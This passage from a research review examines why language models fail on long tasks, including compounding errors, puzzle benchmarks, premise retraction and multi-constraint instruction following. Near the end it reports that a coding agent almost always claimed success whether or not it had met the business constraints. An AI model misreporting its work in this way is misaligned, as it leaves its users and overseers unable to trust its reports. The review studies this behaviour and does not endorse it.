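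The calculation assumes that errors are independent and equally likely at every step. If they aren't, a model with an average accuracy of 99% over 100 steps could complete anywhere from 0% to 99% of its attempts without error. It would complete none if every attempt failed at the same impossible step. It would complete 99% if one attempt in 100 got every step wrong and the rest were perfect.

Self-checking changes the result too. Suppose the model reviews each step, repairs a share c of its errors and wrongly changes a share f of its correct steps. Its accuracy per step becomes

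p(1 − f) + (1 − p)c

If a model that gets 99% of steps right checks its work, repairing 90% of its errors and never spoiling a correct step, its accuracy rises to 99.9% and its chance of getting 100 steps right rises from 37% to 90%. If it also spoils 1% of its correct steps, its accuracy falls to 98.91% and its chance of success to 33%, so it would do better not to check. False alarms matter this much because correct steps outnumber errors by 99 to 1. Singh found that scores dropped when models were told to argue against their own conclusions, which suggests that checking can do this kind of harm in practice.

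### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known test of whether a written procedure helps with a long task. It uses four puzzles of adjustable length. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of n disks to another peg, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2^n − 1 moves. In Checker Jumping, n red and n blue checkers swap sides along a row, which takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves.

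Reasoning models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 solved the small puzzles, but their accuracy fell to zero once the puzzles passed a certain size. Near that size they also began to use fewer reasoning tokens, although they were well below the token limit. Shojaee and colleagues then put the full algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi and for Checker Jumping in the prompt, so that the model only had to carry it out. Accuracy didn't improve, and it still fell to zero at about the same size. They concluded that the models have trouble following logical steps as well as finding them.

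In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply drafted mostly by Claude Opus, Lawsen (2025) blamed the experiment's design. At about ten tokens per move, a 64,000-token answer has room for the moves for only 12 or 13 disks, and models sometimes stopped early on purpose "to avoid making this too long". Lawsen also found a mistake in a third puzzle, River Crossing, where actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too. With six or more pairs and a boat for three, the puzzle has no solution, yet the models scored zero for not solving it. Lawsen then asked four models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for a short program to print the moves for 15 disks. They usually wrote a correct one, though Lawsen ran only a few trials.

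Lawsen was right about River Crossing, and the revised version of the original paper leaves out the impossible cases, along with Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks. But answer length doesn't explain most of the failures. The eight-disk puzzle takes 255 moves, and the model typically made its first wrong move around move 40, long before it could have reached its output limit.

The program doesn't refute the original finding either, because knowing a procedure is different from carrying it out by hand. It does suggest that the algorithm in the prompt gave models like Claude 3.7 Sonnet very little they didn't already know. Shojaee and colleagues reply that Checker Jumping, which is probably less familiar, gave the same result. Even so, the evidence from both sides suggests that lacking a plan was not the models' main problem with these puzzles.

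*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) tested the objection about length by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, then restarting it from the position it had reached. In ten trials at each size, the model still failed consistently from about eight disks. Two copies of the model taking turns did worse and began to struggle at four disks. The two copies rarely broke the rules, but they often moved disks back and forth without making progress.

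On solvable versions of River Crossing, the same model solved puzzles with as many as 100 pairs and a boat for four, which take up to 200 moves. It had the most trouble with five pairs and a boat for three, where the solution is much shorter but very few sequences of moves work. So the number of steps can't be the only thing that makes a task hard.

### A steady error rate can look like a collapse

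The sudden fall to zero is weak evidence of a breakdown in reasoning, though it attracted most of the attention. The table shows a model's chance of solving the Tower of Hanoi perfectly if every move is equally likely to be correct, regardless of the number of disks.

| Disks | Moves | 99% accuracy per move | 99.9% accuracy per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% |
| 6 | 63 | 53% | 94% |
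| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% |
| 9 | 511 | 0.6% | 60% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% |

If a model gets each move right 99% of the time, going from six disks to eight cuts its success rate from 53% to 8%, although it is no worse at any single move. Every extra disk doubles the number of moves, so a model that makes a tenth as many errors can handle only about three more disks. Asking for a few moves at a time would not help much, because one wrong move still makes the trial fail. This may be why Gemini failed at about the same size as the other models had.

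Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, tested newer models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, on nine puzzles and again found abrupt declines. They proposed that a model that follows an algorithm should get worse gradually, while one that relies on learned patterns should fail suddenly. This test can't distinguish the two on puzzles where the number of moves grows exponentially. The paper itself gives the formula behind the table, p raised to the number of moves, and notes that it produces a sharp collapse.

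A constant error rate doesn't fit all the results, however. With 10 disks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet made more than 100 moves before its first mistake, but with 12 it failed before move 50. If every move were equally likely to go wrong, the number of disks shouldn't affect when the first mistake comes.

### Carrying out a plan that someone else supplies

Sinha and colleagues designed a task that gives the model the whole plan and all the knowledge it needs. The prompt contains a dictionary that assigns a number between −99 and 99 to each of a set of five-letter words. In each turn the user names a word, and the model looks up its number and adds it to a running total. The task resembles a reference chain because each total depends on the one before.

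Nearly all the models were almost perfect on the first step. But when they had to answer without reasoning first, even the best of the smaller ones, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting every step right through turn 15. Accuracy on individual steps also fell as the task went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with invented ones, setting the share that were wrong. The more errors the history contained, the more mistakes the models made at turn 100. This happened even in models with hundreds of billions of parameters.

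The effect disappeared in Qwen3 models with thinking turned on, which were just as accurate at turn 100 when every earlier answer in the history was wrong. This may be because their hidden reasoning never referred back to those answers. For models that don't reason first, deleting the earlier turns helped, but telling them to verify their own answers didn't fully solve the problem.

The researchers also measured how many numbers a model could add up in a single answer while being right at least 80% of the time. The limit was 2,176 numbers for GPT-5, 432 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If errors were independent and equally likely at every step, GPT-5's result would mean about one mistake in 10,000 steps. That overstates its reliability on real chains, because a model can add numbers in any order or in separate groups, whereas in the river-gauge review it has to find R1 before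 it can find R2.

These results favour the argument from training. The models made mistakes even with a complete and correct plan, whereas learning to reason made a very large difference. A plan could help more when finding the steps is the hard part. *SokoBench* found that reasoning models got steadily worse on simplified versions of Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes around a warehouse, once a solution needed more than 25 moves. The models had to find the moves themselves, so part of the difficulty could have been in planning.

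### Where the errors come from

Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, suggest a mechanism for the slips. When a model generates a token, a process called attention decides how much weight each earlier token gets. Raju and Netrapalli suppose that these weights are always slightly off, that the resulting errors accumulate as the task gets longer, and that the model produces a wrong token once the total passes a threshold. Their formula has two adjustable numbers: r, which is related to the amount of noise per token, and q, the number of directions in which the error can plausibly go. When q is 2, the formula reduces to

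accuracy = 1 − exp(−1 ÷ (r × c²))

where c is the length of the task. If r is 0.0001, accuracy is 98% at length 50, 63% at length 100 and 22% at length 200. A constant error rate would start to lower accuracy immediately, but here accuracy stays close to 100% for a while and then drops.

They tested the formula on eight tasks, using Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-R1 and about 200,000 prompts. In their version of the Tower of Hanoi, they shuffled the labels on ten disks so that models couldn't rely on memorised solutions, and gave a simple rule for choosing the disk at each move. Accuracy still fell as they asked for more moves. The formula fitted this decline well, while a constant, independent error rate fitted their data poorly. The formula didn't fit Gemini 2.5 Pro's results on ordinary addition, possibly because the model uses different methods for numbers of different lengths.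 When the prompt made it use a single method, the formula fitted again.

A formula with two adjustable numbers can fit many falling curves, and a version in which the errors grow more slowly fitted about as well. The results are good evidence that errors accumulate even when the model has the algorithm, but they don't confirm that attention is the cause.

One of their experiments gives more support to explicit structure. They had Gemini 2.5 Flash turn numbers into polynomials before multiplying them, so that 7,869 became 7x³ + 8x² + 6x + 9. The powers of x act as tags that identify the place of each digit. With this prompt, Flash multiplied more accurately than either Flash or the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro did with the plain prompt. Identifiers such as E2 and R1 might similarly reduce slips by making it easier to find the right item among many similar ones. But the prompt also prescribed a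 different method of multiplication, so either the method or the tags could explain the improvement.

Errors aren't always spread evenly across a task. In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) gave models the best strategy for a puzzle and had them make one move per call, seeing only the current position. This generally worked better than asking for the whole solution at once. In the Tower of Hanoi, o4-mini's error rate was low at every step. In Checker Jumping, most moves almost never went wrong, but on the larger boards a few went wrong more than half the time.

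Having the model attempt such a move several times and taking a vote doesn't help, because it keeps making the same mistake. Instead, whenever the attempts disagreed, Pushkin and Abbé had the model predict eight moves ahead from both the current position and the previous one. They then chose the move by a vote over these predictions. With 13 checkers of each colour, which takes 195 moves, o4-mini solved the puzzle in 76% of runs with this method and in none with ordinary voting. GPT-5.2, at low effort, solved it in 80% of runs with 17 of each colour, which takes 323 moves.

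The gain comes from a harness that makes many calls, so it isn't evidence about prompts. It does suggest that a useful check compares the result with something else, such as the bench measurement. A reviewer who only redoes the arithmetic with the data sheet's 1.5 watts will get 55 °C every time and is less likely to find the mistake. The difficult moves also differed a lot between models, so a prompt writer would have trouble knowing which steps to spell out.

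### How newer models do

*LongCoT*, released in April 2026, is a much harder test of long reasoning. Experts wrote its 2,500 problems in chemistry, mathematics, computer science, chess and logic. Each problem has a short question and a checkable answer, but solving it requires working through a graph of interdependent steps over tens to hundreds of thousands of reasoning tokens. Frontier models can manage each step on its own, but at release GPT-5.2 solved 9.8% of the problems and Gemini 3 Pro solved 6.1%.

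Accumulated errors could account for scores that low. In a problem with 100 dependent steps, a model that got each step right 97.7% of the time would succeed only about 10% of the time. But the model also has to discover the graph, and we can't tell from the scores how often it failed to. Giving models the graph with the question would help to separate these failures from accumulated errors. A large gain would mean that organising the work was the main difficulty, and would be strong evidence that explicit structure helps. Both companies have since released several stronger models, so these scores are a poor guide to what the best ones can do now.

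More recent models still do worse as tasks get longer. *Is Your Long-Horizon Benchmark Really Deep?* (2026) tested six models on multi-segment tasks in a computer terminal. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed 47% of the tasks and GPT-6.1 Sol passed 44%. No model passed 29 of the 90 tasks that had results from all six. Sonnet passed an average of 88% of the segments it reached, while the weakest model, GLM-5.3-Flash, passed 74%. Over six segments, their success rates fell to 47% and 16%. These results clearly show compounding, but they don't show that the errors are independent. Each segment's pass rate counts only the runs that reached it, so multiplying the rates gives the overall success rate whether or not the errors are related.

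*Openhagen Worlds* (2026), which simulates scientific research, shows a similar gap between short and long tasks. A strong model at a very high effort setting solved most single questions and short campaigns, but only 8 of 14 campaigns with eight stages. The benchmark's reference solver, an oracle, completed 13. GPT-6.1 Sol still solved at least seven out of eight single questions after the designers made them harder, for instance by adding a few faulty test results. *Openhagen Worlds* attributes the remaining difficulty to long campaigns that strain memory and planning. Fourteen campaigns is a small sample, but the result fits the idea that written records are more likely to be useful on long tasks than on merely difficult ones.

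Current systems can sometimes handle long chains, though. In *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026), a model computed MD5, a standard procedure that turns any data into a short code, in 196 steps, with tool calls that depended on earlier results. The paper presents this as evidence against the view that compounding errors set a hard limit. The experiment used repeated attempts to keep some of the arithmetic reliable, so the result also shows how much a harness can help.

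Models can reason well over long documents. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-LCR v1.1*, which tests reasoning over documents of 10,000 to 100,000 tokens, the best model scores 88.7%. *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) found that models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 did well on several basic tasks in prompts of about 128,000 tokens, but that performance dropped sharply as the tasks became harder. This suggests that in an engineering review, the number of pages matters less than what the model has to do with the references in them.

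### When the evidence changes

In a long review, the model also has to notice when an earlier fact no longer holds. *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?* (Park, Lim and Choi, 2026) tests this by removing a premise after the model has used it. In the simplest task, the model must choose the candidate who has priority or, if nobody does, the one with the highest score. The user states that B has priority, and the model chooses B. The user then withdraws that statement and asks again. B also has the highest score in half the cases, so the answer should change only in the other half.

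The researchers tested ten open-weight models with up to 32 billion parameters, and also adapted three existing sets of problems. bAbI requires tracking a changing situation, while FOLIO and ProofWriter require logical deduction. The table shows average accuracy before and after the withdrawal. The last two columns are for runs in which the model gave a brief reason before its second answer.

| Task | Before | Should stay, direct answer | Should change, direct answer | Should stay, with reason | Should change, with reason |
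|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 100.0% | 46.7% | 93.1% | 74.5% | 91.8% |
| bAbI | 76.1% | 64.5% | 56.4% | 79.8% | 80.1% |
| FOLIO | 63.1% | 30.9% | 81.3% | 53.5% | 80.9% |
| ProofWriter | 52.7% | 28.6% | 42.3% | 41.2% | 58.4% |

On three of the four tasks, the models were much worse at keeping a correct answer than at changing one. They often abandoned a conclusion along with one reason for it, even though another reason still supported it. In some of the written explanations, this happened because the model treated a candidate who had lost priority as if they had been ruled out.

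The error that Park and colleagues found could easily occur in the river-gauge review. Suppose the new radio fails C1 because the box gets too hot, and fails C9 because it costs $450. If the team then withdraws the chamber test behind E4, nobody knows how hot the box gets, but the radio is still too expensive. A model would make this error if it approved the change because the temperature objection had lost its support.

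Writing a brief reason raised accuracy from 46.7% to 74.5% on the candidates that should stay. The experiment didn't include frontier models or long hidden reasoning, and the candidate task is so simple that the strongest models may rarely get it wrong. The result is therefore more useful for identifying a kind of error than for estimating how often current models make it.

Park and colleagues also told five of the models to review the remaining evidence before answering, but this helped much less. When the models answered directly, accuracy on cases that should stay the same rose by an average of 3.2 points, compared with 1.4 for a general request to be accurate. The gain was 8.6 points for the candidates, but accuracy on FOLIO fell by 0.8 points. Fine-tuning on examples worked much better, although the benefit carried over only partly to other kinds of task.

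The researchers also tested whether the models were keeping their first answer regardless of the evidence or misreading the evidence. They blocked attention from the last token of the prompt to either the first answer or the evidence. On the candidates that should stay, blocking attention to the first answer raised accuracy by only 0.9 points, while blocking attention to the evidence lowered it by 12.3. The other tasks showed no consistent pattern, and differences between the runs make the comparison less reliable. But on this task, the first answer doesn't seem to have been the main problem.

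The user's message already gave the models the equivalent of a status label, because it identified the exact statement that no longer held. The models often failed to work out which conclusions still had support. Marking E6 as withdrawn may therefore help less than recording that C1 depends on R2 and E7, which shows the model where to look next. AI researchers used a similar idea in the 1970s when they built truth maintenance systems, which recorded the justification for each conclusion so that they could revise it when an assumption changed.

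### Information spread over many conversations

Evidence may also arrive in separate conversations, and the model can be shown all or only part of that history. *Can LLMs Reason Over Long Horizons?* (2026) compared five strategies on LongMemEval, a test in which the facts needed for an answer are spread across many conversations. A Mistral model scored 19.2% with the full history and 66.4% with only the recent part. A Qwen model scored 9.0% with the recent part and 45.4% with a hybrid strategy.

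No strategy was best for every model, but choosing the right material clearly made a big difference. That is a choice about content rather than layout. This selection could also explain why some people find a structured summary improves a long conversation, because whoever writes the summary leaves out most of the old material.

### Proofs with explicit dependencies

Formal proofs resemble the structured version of the review, since the writer has to state what each step relies on. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) tests whether models can check such proofs. The errors include applying a rule to a formula that doesn't hold at that point, much like relying on E6 after March. A model that rejects a proof normally gets credit only if it identifies the same error as the checking program, so lucky guesses are less likely to count. A test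 of status labels would benefit from the same scoring rule, because a reviewer can reject a radio for the wrong reason.

*Assessing LLM Program Reasoning through Equivalence Proofs* (2026) has models write proofs that a changed program still behaves like the original. A proof may include assumptions, which a separate solver then tests. The models made very different mistakes in their first attempts at 200 tasks. Luna, one of OpenAI's models, broke a rule in 77 tasks and failed to link a premise in 57. GLM's most common mistake was making an assumption that the solver refuted, which it did in 32 tasks. For Sol and Opus, no single kind of invalid reasoning appeared in more than seven tasks.

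Strong models can evidently keep track of assumptions and dependencies when the notation requires it, so a model could probably add the status labels to a long review itself, and the team would only have to tell it what had changed. But none of these experiments gave a model the same evidence with and without status labels, so they can't show whether the labels improve its reasoning, for example whether "withdrawn" next to E6 works any better than the sentence about March in the prose version.

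## How many constraints models can satisfy together

A model can meet nearly all of its constraints in each answer and still rarely meet every one. If it satisfies each constraint 97% of the time and its failures are independent, it will meet all of twelve constraints in about 69% of its answers (0.97^12) and all of forty in about 30%. Errors along a chain of steps compound in the same way, but constraints don't have to depend on one another for this to happen.

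Researchers report both the share of individual constraints met and the all-met rate, which is the share of answers that satisfy every constraint. The all-met rate matters more when a single failure spoils the result, as when a radio passes eleven tests but its case lets in water.

Failures on different constraints may not be independent. If a model meets 97% of twelve constraints on average, the share of answers that meet all twelve could be as low as 64%, if no answer breaks more than one constraint, or as high as 97%, if the same 3% of answers break all twelve.

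Real results vary almost as widely. *When Instructions Multiply* (Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues, 2025) gave models writing tasks with up to ten compatible instructions. *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) reports that GPT-4o followed 85% of the instructions when there were ten. If its failures were independent, it would have followed all ten 20% of the time, close to the actual 21%. *AGENTIF* (Qi, Peng and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 707 instructions based on the system prompts of 50 real agents, with an average of 11.9 constraints per instruction. OpenAI's o1-mini met 59.8% of the constraints. If its failures were independent, it would have met every constraint in well under 1% of the instructions, but it did so in 26.9%, probably because the instructions differed a lot in length and difficulty and the failures were concentrated in the hard ones. The best model met every constraint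 in 27.2% of the instructions, though these models are all from 2024 and early 2025.

The measured rate also depends on how the answers are checked. Harada and colleagues' rate was 21% when a program checked the answers, but 66% when GPT-4o judged them instead.

### One to twelve constraints

The most systematic recent measurement comes from *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (Vasileva, 2026), which tested 15 models on a benchmark called Constraint Saturation Evaluation. Each prompt asks for a short text that meets between one and twelve constraints, such as an exact number of paragraphs or a letter that must not appear. Vasileva drew the constraints from 36 types, removed impossible combinations from the main test, and used a program to check whether each constraint was met.

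The all-met rate of the strongest model, GPT-5.5, fell below half at seven constraints. For 12 of the 15 models, the rate fell below half at three or fewer. The table shows the share of constraints that four of the models met and the number of constraints at which each model's all-met rate first fell below half.

| Model | One constraint | Four | Seven | Twelve | All-met rate below half at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
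| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 90.5% | 83.8% | 53.0% | 7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 78.9% | 83.5% | 73.0% | 37.2% | 6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.5% | 59.6% | 38.7% | 17.9% | 4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 64.3% | 59.3% | 50.8% | 31.7% | 2 |

Vasileva attributes the collapse to small failure rates adding up across constraints, since failures within an answer were nearly independent (the average correlation between pairs was 0.067). This can't fully explain GPT-5.5's decline. If it had kept its 98.4% success rate on single constraints, it would have met all seven 89% of the time. Its all-met rate fell much further because each constraint became harder to meet when there were others. Failures can all become more common as the list grows and still be nearly independent of one another.

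Current models can probably satisfy more than seven constraints together. The test didn't include GPT-6 or Claude Fable, and some of its constraints are very odd, such as requiring sentence lengths to read the same forwards and backwards. The average model met even a single constraint only 71% of the time. Output limits also lowered some scores. Opus 4.7 moved from tenth place to second when Vasileva raised its limit from 4,096 tokens to 16,384.

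In a follow-up experiment, Vasileva tested three models, including GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, with and without an instruction to plan before writing, using the same token budget. The instruction made almost no difference to the share of constraints met, and GPT-5.5's threshold fell from eight constraints to seven with it. Two of the models wrote a plan every time and the third did so 56% of the time, so they weren't simply ignoring the instruction. This supports the argument that strong models gain little from being told how to work. It is weaker evidence about plans written by someone else, because the instruction contained no information about the constraints.

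Giving a model five attempts and counting the best one helped more. The largest gains in the all-met rate were 22 to 24 points, on three other models. If the attempts had been independent, the rate would have risen by more than 50 points, but a model tends to repeat the same mistake, as with the difficult moves in Checker Jumping.

### Constraints attached to sections

Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues (2026), in *LIFT*, report much higher scores. In their benchmark, LIFT-Bench, a model writes a document on a given topic. Most prompts include an outline and attach each constraint to one section, for example requiring the history section to be in German. The other tasks, which they call flat tasks, have no outline, and every constraint applies to the whole document. The score is essentially the average share of constraints met. The results for nine of the 17 models are below.

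| Model | Constraints on sections | Constraints on the whole document |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.96 | 0.71 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.94 | 0.81 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.94 | 0.66 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.90 | 0.72 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.88 | 0.65 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.86 | 0.60 |
| Qwen3.8 | 0.86 | 0.73 |
| GPT-5 nano | 0.59 | 0.71 |

The score of 0.96 on tasks with dozens of constraints and the all-met rate below half at seven constraints differ mostly because of how they are scored. If GPT-5.5 met each of forty constraints 96% of the time, with independent failures, it would meet all forty in only 20% of its documents. Another reason is that Vasileva tested many older and weaker models. GPT-5.5, which appears in both studies, met 80% of the constraints in Vasileva's test, averaged over all prompt lengths. That is between its two scores on LIFT-Bench, as one might expect for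 constraints that apply to the whole of a short text.

LIFT-Bench is also more lenient. A language model judges whether answers meet the constraints on content, and when Goldstein and colleagues compared its judgments with those of human annotators, it had accepted 45 of the 78 answers that the humans rejected.

The table doesn't isolate the effect of organising constraints by section, because the flat tasks differ from the sectioned ones in other ways, any of which could lower their scores. Flat tasks apply constraints to the whole document, which can make the same constraint harder to satisfy. A model can easily write one paragraph in capitals, for example, but a whole document in capitals may also have to contain working code. The flat tasks also came from a separate run of the software that generates the benchmark. They state their constraints in running prose, and nothing checks that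 all the constraints in a task are compatible.

GPT-5 nano did better on the flat tasks, which we wouldn't expect if structure helped models in general. This is probably because flat tasks have at most ten constraints. On short documents with an outline, nano's score fell from 0.71 to 0.47 as the constraints became denser. The number of constraints doesn't explain why the stronger models did worse on flat tasks, though. When Goldstein and colleagues compared only tasks with ten constraints or fewer, every model except Qwen3.8 still scored significantly lower on the flat ones.

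A clean test would present the same section constraints once as a list and once as paragraphs. The benchmark's software can already format constraints in several ways, including as a bulleted list and as an outline with the constraints inserted, but the released tasks don't use these options.

Goldstein and colleagues also measured how adding constraints to other parts of a document affected a section's score, which is more useful to know for a long review. Each step up in constraint density lowered the section's score by 0.4% for Opus 4.8 and 1.5% for GPT-5.5, compared with 5.5% for nano. Strong models can apparently handle many constraints when each one applies to its own part of the answer.

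When the judge received the full request and the whole document, it accepted 68 of the 78 bad answers, far more than when it received only the passage the constraint applied to. An engineering team could therefore have a model check one constraint at a time, with only the evidence for that constraint. The dependency entries in the river-gauge review would show which evidence to include.

### The same rules in different layouts

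*Prompt Design at Scale* comes closer to a clean test because it varies both the number of rules and their format. Five models wrote short essays with 10 to 160 rules to follow, most of which required or banned a particular word. The same rules appeared in Markdown, plain text, prose or a table, and a program checked whether the essays followed them.

The overall pattern was the same across formats. Claude Sonnet 5 followed every rule in 94% of its essays with ten rules, 75% with 20 and 24% with 40. With 80 rules, no model followed them all in more than 2% of essays. There is also no fixed number of constraints a model can handle. Sonnet usually succeeded with ten rules, while GPT-5.5 succeeded less than half the time with seven of Vasileva's constraints, which are much harder than including a word.

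The drop looks smaller when expressed per rule. If failures were independent, the rates at which Sonnet met every rule would imply that it followed each one 99.4% of the time when given ten rules and 96.5% when given 40.

When given 40 or 80 rules, four of the five models followed about the same share of them in prose or a table as in plain text. The difference was within about a point for prose and within 2.5 points for a table. The exception was Gemini 3.5 Flash, which scored 18 points lower with prose than with plain text at 40 rules. In many of those responses, the visible answer contained no essay, only a fragment of what looked like the model's hidden checking of the rules. That is a serious fault for anyone using the model, but it doesn't mean the model understood the prose less well.

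For most models, the placement of the rules mattered more than their format, but its effect differed between models. When 160 rules were moved from the system prompt to the user's message, the share of rules followed rose by 6.6 percentage points for Claude Haiku and fell by 8.7 points for Gemini.

This is good evidence that, for most models, layout matters little for a list of separate rules, as the third position predicts. It can't show whether layout matters when the items depend on one another, because a ban on one word is unrelated to a ban on another, so there are no relationships for a layout to make clear.

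In *Instruction Stacking Collapse*, Anand and Chattaraj (2026) tested whether reorganising instructions helps models follow more of them. They combined up to 20 instructions at random, then had Sonnet 4.6 rewrite each set as a numbered checklist with category headings. Sonnet 4.6 also merged overlapping instructions, specified which should take priority in a conflict, and added a final reminder to check every item. Averaged over sets of 8 to 20 instructions, the share of instructions followed rose by 11.0 percentage points for GPT-5-mini and 3.3 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. It fell by 1.2 points for Sonnet 4.6, well within the margin of error.

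Anand and Chattaraj also tried padding the original, and sorting the instructions by category without rewriting them. These are the results for sets of 20.

| Prompt | Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original instructions | 62.7% | 45.3% | 20.4% |
| Rewritten checklist | 56.0% | 50.3% | 32.2% |
| Padded original | 48.6% | 48.2% | 21.2% |
| Sorted by category | 50.1% | 46.3% | 21.4% |

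In the GPT-5-mini controls, neither extra length nor sorting came close to matching the gain from the checklist. In single runs with larger models, the checklist changed the scores of Claude Opus, Gemini Pro and GPT-5.5 by −2.0, −1.0 and +4.0 points, respectively. Anand and Chattaraj suggest that a strong model already infers how the instructions fit together as it reads them, and that writing this out therefore helps only weaker models.

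Sonnet's scores fit that explanation badly. Sorting the instructions by category lowered its score by more than 12 points, which shouldn't happen to a model that does its own sorting. Many of the random sets were also impossible to satisfy in full, because some instructions conflict. An instruction to answer in JSON, for example, rules out nine of the others. The checklist noted which instruction to prioritise, and some of GPT-5-mini's gain may have come from that added information rather than from the layout.

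### Counting rules and repeating them

Kutomanov argues that the number of instructions is a poor measure of difficulty, because instructions that apply to the same text restrict one another. In Harada and colleagues' coding tasks, Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept its lines under 80 characters 97% of the time when that was the only style rule and 2% of the time when there were five others. One of the others required a licence notice, which a model could easily paste in with long lines. If long lines in the notice caused the drop, it had little to do with how many rules the model could keep track of.

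To avoid this problem, Kutomanov used rules that can't interfere with each other. Each rule required GPT-4o mini to replace one word with another in a meaningless text, so every replacement was either right or wrong. Across 642,430 replacements, the model could follow about 37 or 38 rules at once and still get 95% of the replacements right. When every word in the text needed replacing, it could follow only 18 or 19. These figures are for a single small model from 2024, and 95% is not a demanding standard.

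The paper also reviews earlier experiments on repeating instructions. In one from 2024, MMMT-IF, models answered questions about images over as many as 20 turns while the user gradually added up to six requirements for the answers. Repeating all the requirements at the end of the input raised the share that models met by an average of 22.3 percentage points. Repetition adds no information, so the gain came purely from how the requirements were presented. Part of the difficulty was finding requirements scattered through the conversation.

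*Did You Forget What I Asked?* (2026) found a similar benefit from reminders when models had to follow formatting instructions while doing another task. The other task reduced compliance with the formatting instructions by 2 to 21%, and the drop was largest for instructions about the end of the answer. Emphasising the instruction and repeating it at the end of the prompt restored compliance to 90–100%, but the reminder became unreliable when there were several constraints. The experiment didn't separate the effect of repetition from that of emphasis.

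Newer models may need such reminders less. But if the requirements for the river-gauge stations had come up over months of messages, listing the current ones together next to the request would probably still help.

### Constraints that affect one another

Nearly all of these experiments constrain what a text contains or how it looks. In engineering and scheduling, one choice often affects several constraints. A larger battery would help the river-gauge station run for twelve months (C2), but it would also add weight (C5) and cost (C9). Fixing one failure can cause another, so a model can't find an acceptable design by handling each constraint separately.

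The difference matters less when the model only has to review a finished proposal, because the weight, cost and temperature then have definite values, and the model can check each against its limit. But one wrong value can still affect several verdicts. Vasileva found something similar in the few pairs of constraints that tended to fail together. For instance, a text with the wrong number of sentences broke every constraint that depended on that number. In the review, a mistake about the inside temperature would affect both C1 and C2. Stating what depends on what could help a model see which verdicts such a mistake affects, but rules about wording offer few chances to test that.

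Ivanov, Rana and Prabhakaran (2026), in *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?*, directly tested how coding agents handle interacting constraints in software for running a business. In one task, two customers order 40 and 30 chairs with different deadlines and budgets. The agent must divide the stock between them, arrange to make the rest, keep a profit margin of at least 25% and minimise purchasing costs.

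With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the agent scored above 80% on simple tasks such as choosing the cheapest supplier. Performance broke down once tasks involved five or more decisions and five or more constraints. As tasks got harder, the agent first found plans that worked but cost too much, and then stopped satisfying the constraints at all. GPT-5 showed the same decline.

Explicit structure might prevent some of these failures. For example, the agent sometimes looked up the rules on margins and delivery times correctly but left them out of its later reasoning. Other failures don't look preventable this way. When told to buy only from American suppliers, the agent wrote code that searched supplier names for words such as "American" and ignored the field that recorded each supplier's country. It had understood the constraint, so stating it more clearly would not have helped. The agent also almost always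 reported success, whether or not it had met the constraints.

The study covered only 20 scenarios, used models from 2025 and did not compare different ways of presenting the constraints. The N-Queens experiment varied the prompt, but the model had only one queen left to place and so had almost nothing to trade off. A better example is the logic puzzles that GPT-5.4-nano solved more often with an output template, although the template set the format of the answer, not how the prompt stated the constraints.

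## Whether models follow the plans they are given

A comparison of prompts with and without a plan is informative only if the model uses the plan. Suppose the river-gauge team tells a model to check the status of every figure before calculating, but the model skips the check and uses the old 60 °C limit. Its wrong verdict doesn't show that status checks are useless, because it never made one. Even if the model reaches the right verdict, the plan may not be the reason, since the model might have made the check without being told to.

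Partial compliance also makes real effects harder to detect. If a plan raises the success rate by 20 percentage points when the model follows it and has no effect otherwise, a model that follows it in 30% of runs gains 6 points on average. With 100 runs with the plan, 100 without it, and a success rate of about half, the standard error of the difference is about 7 points, so the experiment would probably miss the gain. Something similar happened on SkillsBench, where agents often did not open the skills they had written for themselves.

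### Scoring a run against its plan

Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), in *From Plan to Action*, studied plan compliance in 21,120 runs of SWE-agent, a harness in which a model fixes bugs in real software. SWE-agent's standard plan has four steps:

- Navigation: find and read the relevant files.
- Reproduction: write a new test that fails because of the bug.
- Patch: edit the code to fix the bug.
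- Validation: test the edited code.

A program assigned each of the agent's actions to one of these steps or marked it as outside the plan. Two researchers labelled 320 actions by hand, and their labels agreed almost perfectly with the program's.

From the labels, Liu and colleagues calculated three scores for each run:

coverage = planned steps that occurred ÷ planned steps

order = planned steps that first occurred in the right relative order ÷ planned steps

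fidelity = planned steps ÷ (planned steps + kinds of unplanned step that occurred)

Overall compliance is the geometric mean of the coverage, order and fidelity scores. Only the first occurrence of a step affects the order score, so an agent can return to an earlier step without penalty.

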